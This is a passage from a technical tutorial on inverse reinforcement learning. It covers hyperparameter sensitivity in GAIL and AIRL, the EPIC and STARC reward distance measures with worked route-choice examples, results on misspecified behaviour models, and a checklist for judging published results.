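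The discount factor was one of the most important settings, and values from 0.97 to 0.99 worked well on every task. Rescaling the observations helped on some tasks and hurt on others, and it often mattered more than the choice of RL algorithm or reward formula. Some settings also interacted. Without a penalty to keep the discriminator simple, its best learning rate was 100 to 300 times lower than the agent's, so a researcher who compared penalties at a single learning rate could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

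One result shows how a true-reward score can mislead. GAIL's reward formula, −log(1 − D), is always positive, so an agent can earn more by making the episode last longer. On tasks where good behaviour lasts longer, such as walking without falling over, this formula did much better than the other formulas. The advantage disappeared when Orsini and colleagues corrected for episode length, because the agents had been benefiting from the formula's bias toward long episodes as well as from the demonstrations.

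The best settings also depended on the source of the demonstrations. AIRL's reward formula worked best with demonstrations from trained agents, but GAIL's worked best with human ones. With human demonstrations, it was also better to give the discriminator states without actions. Only two tasks had human data, so the specific recommendations may not generalise, but the differences are reason to doubt that results from artificial demonstrators carry over to human ones. AIRL's shaping term had little effect on the scores, but the study didn't measure transfer, which the term is meant to improve.

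### Measuring the distance between rewards

When researchers do know the true reward, they can compare the learned reward with it directly. Subtracting one from the other works poorly because rewards with very different values can represent the same preferences. In 2020, Adam Gleave and colleagues proposed a better measure, EPIC, which removes the effect of shaping and then calculates how strongly the two rewards correlate. EPIC doesn't need a transition model, but the user has to choose which states and actions to average over.

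STARC, a family of measures that Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed in 2023, uses the transition model and discount factor. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, use a version with three steps:

1. For each reward, take all the versions that differ only by shaping or by moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action, as in the ferry example. Pick the version with the smallest sum of squares.
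2. Divide each result by its length.
3. Take half the distance between the two.

Suppose a driver chooses between routes A, B and C every morning, with true rewards of −1, −2 and −3. The first step amounts to subtracting the average reward, −2, from each of these, which gives 1, 0 and −1.

| Learned rewards for A, B and C | Effect on the ranking | Ordinary distance from the truth | STARC distance |
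|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 6, 4 | None | 13.9 | 0 |
| −2, −1, −3 | A and B change places | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| −3, −2, −1 | Reversed | 2.8 | 1 |

The ordinary distance makes the harmless reward look worst. A STARC distance of 0 means that two rewards rank all policies the same way, and 1 means that they rank them in opposite orders. The distance also limits how much true reward an agent can lose by acting on the learned one. (Skalse and Abate describe 0.5 as the distance between nearly perpendicular rewards, but by their formula that distance is about 0.71, and 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees.)

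These measures work well in benchmarks, where the true reward is available. In deployment, the user can only measure distances between learned rewards, for example after refitting with a different prior. A large distance shows that the setting matters, but a small one shows only that the two fits agree, and both could be wrong. The result also applies only to the transition model used in the calculation. The distance between the two ferry rewards is 0 today, but if half the ferries were late, the rewards would rank the ferry and the road in opposite orders and the distance would be 1.

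### Which wrong assumptions are harmless

Skalse and Abate (2022) study what a learner with unlimited data will infer if the expert doesn't follow the assumed behaviour model. The learner succeeds by their weaker standard if the learned reward has the same best policies as the true one, and by their stricter standard if it ranks all policies the same way.

| Assumed model | Departures that leave the best policies correct | Departures that leave the whole ranking correct |
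|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann-rational | Any behaviour that includes every action and favours the best ones | Only a wrong β |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple description | Only a wrong temperature |
| Optimal | None | None |

The condition in the first entry is fairly easy to meet, since it requires only that the best action be the most common one. If a driver takes the best route on half of all days and two others on 30% and 20%, a Boltzmann learner identifies the best route, whatever the reason for these proportions. A driver who takes route A out of habit but would be happier with B does not meet the condition.

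The result for β is consistent with the earlier examples in which a wrong β did harm. The theorem assumes that the learner can fit the behaviour exactly, which a limit on the weights may prevent. It also guarantees a correct ranking only in the observed environment, so the same wrong β can still distort predictions about roadworks.

A wrong discount factor or transition model can give the wrong optimal policies under all three models. Skalse and Abate's *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) extends the result for transitions to any policy that can be calculated from Q\*. It also proves that any error in the discount factor or transition model, however small, leads to STARC errors of about 0.5 or more for some rewards. A nearly correct discount factor therefore doesn't guarantee nearly correct policies, although Skalse and Abate presumed in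 2022 that it would.

### How a small error becomes a large one

In the bridge example, suppose the learner knows the rewards of both roads and infers the bridge's, but assumes γ = 0.91 when the driver's is 0.9. It infers −2.97 for the bridge instead of −3. With the correct γ, the inferred reward predicts that the driver takes the side road on 34% of days instead of 33%.

Now suppose the true rewards are 89 for the side road and −103 for the bridge, which are shaped versions of the earlier rewards and produce the same behaviour. With the same error in γ, the learner infers −101.87 for the bridge. The predicted share of the side road is then 58%, so the learned reward favours the wrong route. The driver's choice depends on a small difference between two large numbers, so an error of about 1% in γ is enough to reverse the predicted choice.

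Skalse and Abate prove a similar result for small errors in the observed behaviour. A driver with β = 1 takes route A 50.25% of the time if it is better than route B by 0.01, and 49.75% of the time if it is worse by 0.01. An error of half a percentage point can therefore reverse the ranking and give the maximum STARC distance of 1. Choosing the wrong route here loses only 0.01 of reward per trip. The mistake would be more serious if the driver had strong preferences but was extremely careless, so that the true β was far below 1.

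In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) also construct small biases in behaviour that cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. They give conditions under which the reward error is at most proportional to the error in the behaviour model, and support the theory with experiments on simulated and human data. According to Skalse and Abate, the analysis assumes that a single reward fits the data best, and many of the results assume strong log-concavity. Under strong log-concavity, the log-likelihood curves downward by at least a fixed amount in every direction, so a small change in the data can't move its peak far.

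Suppose waiting is the only feature in the driver's reward. Changing route A's share from 80% to 81% raises the inferred weight from 0.693 to 0.725. Changing it from 99% to 98% lowers the weight from 2.30 to 1.95, a shift about 11 times as large, because the likelihood is much flatter there. If the weight on distance is also unknown and the learner sees only commutes, the likelihood is completely flat in one direction, and the conditions fail.

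The two sets of results are compatible. Skalse and Abate consider every possible reward, and one bad case is enough to rule out a guarantee. Hong and colleagues assume conditions that exclude the bad cases. A feature list, a normalisation or a prior can sometimes exclude those cases too. For example, a prior concentrated on rewards of around 1 makes 89 and −103 very unlikely. Skalse and Abate also note that if the expert cares about only one transition, a wrong discount factor does no harm because it doesn't change which policies are best. But a restriction only helps if the true reward satisfies it, and Skalse and Abate criticise Hong and colleagues for not establishing whether strong log-concavity usually holds.

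Chan and colleagues showed in simulations of biased people that large errors can occur without carefully constructed cases. A user can check for problems by refitting with slightly different discount factors, transition probabilities and choice frequencies. If the predictions for a new environment change sharply, the learned reward isn't safe to use there. If they barely change, the fit is at least stable under small errors in these inputs.

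### A checklist for published results

1. **How did the researchers choose the settings?** If they used the true reward, expect worse results on a task without one. Look for the number of settings they tried and the spread across random seeds.
2. **Did every method get the same amount of tuning?** For *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the researchers used β = 1 throughout and ran the rival methods with their suggested settings, which may not have suited the new tasks.
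3. **Who gave the demonstrations?** Results with trained agents may not carry over to people.
4. **Did they test the reward or only the policy?** A stronger test trains a new agent from scratch on the finished reward.
5. **What changed between training and testing?** New starting points are a weaker test than new transitions or a new discount factor.
6. **Does the reward beat simple alternatives?** A hand-written reward shows whether learning was worth the trouble. In a changed environment, log π shows whether the method learned more than a record of the behaviour.
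7. **Which inputs did they fix by hand, and did they vary them?** The discount factor and transition model belong on this list, along with the features, the prior and β.
8. **If they report a distance to the true reward, which one is it?** An ordinary distance can be large for a harmless reward, and a STARC distance applies only to the environment used to calculate it.
9. **Does the theory cover the case at hand?** A guarantee may require unlimited data, an exact fit or a true reward within the chosen class.
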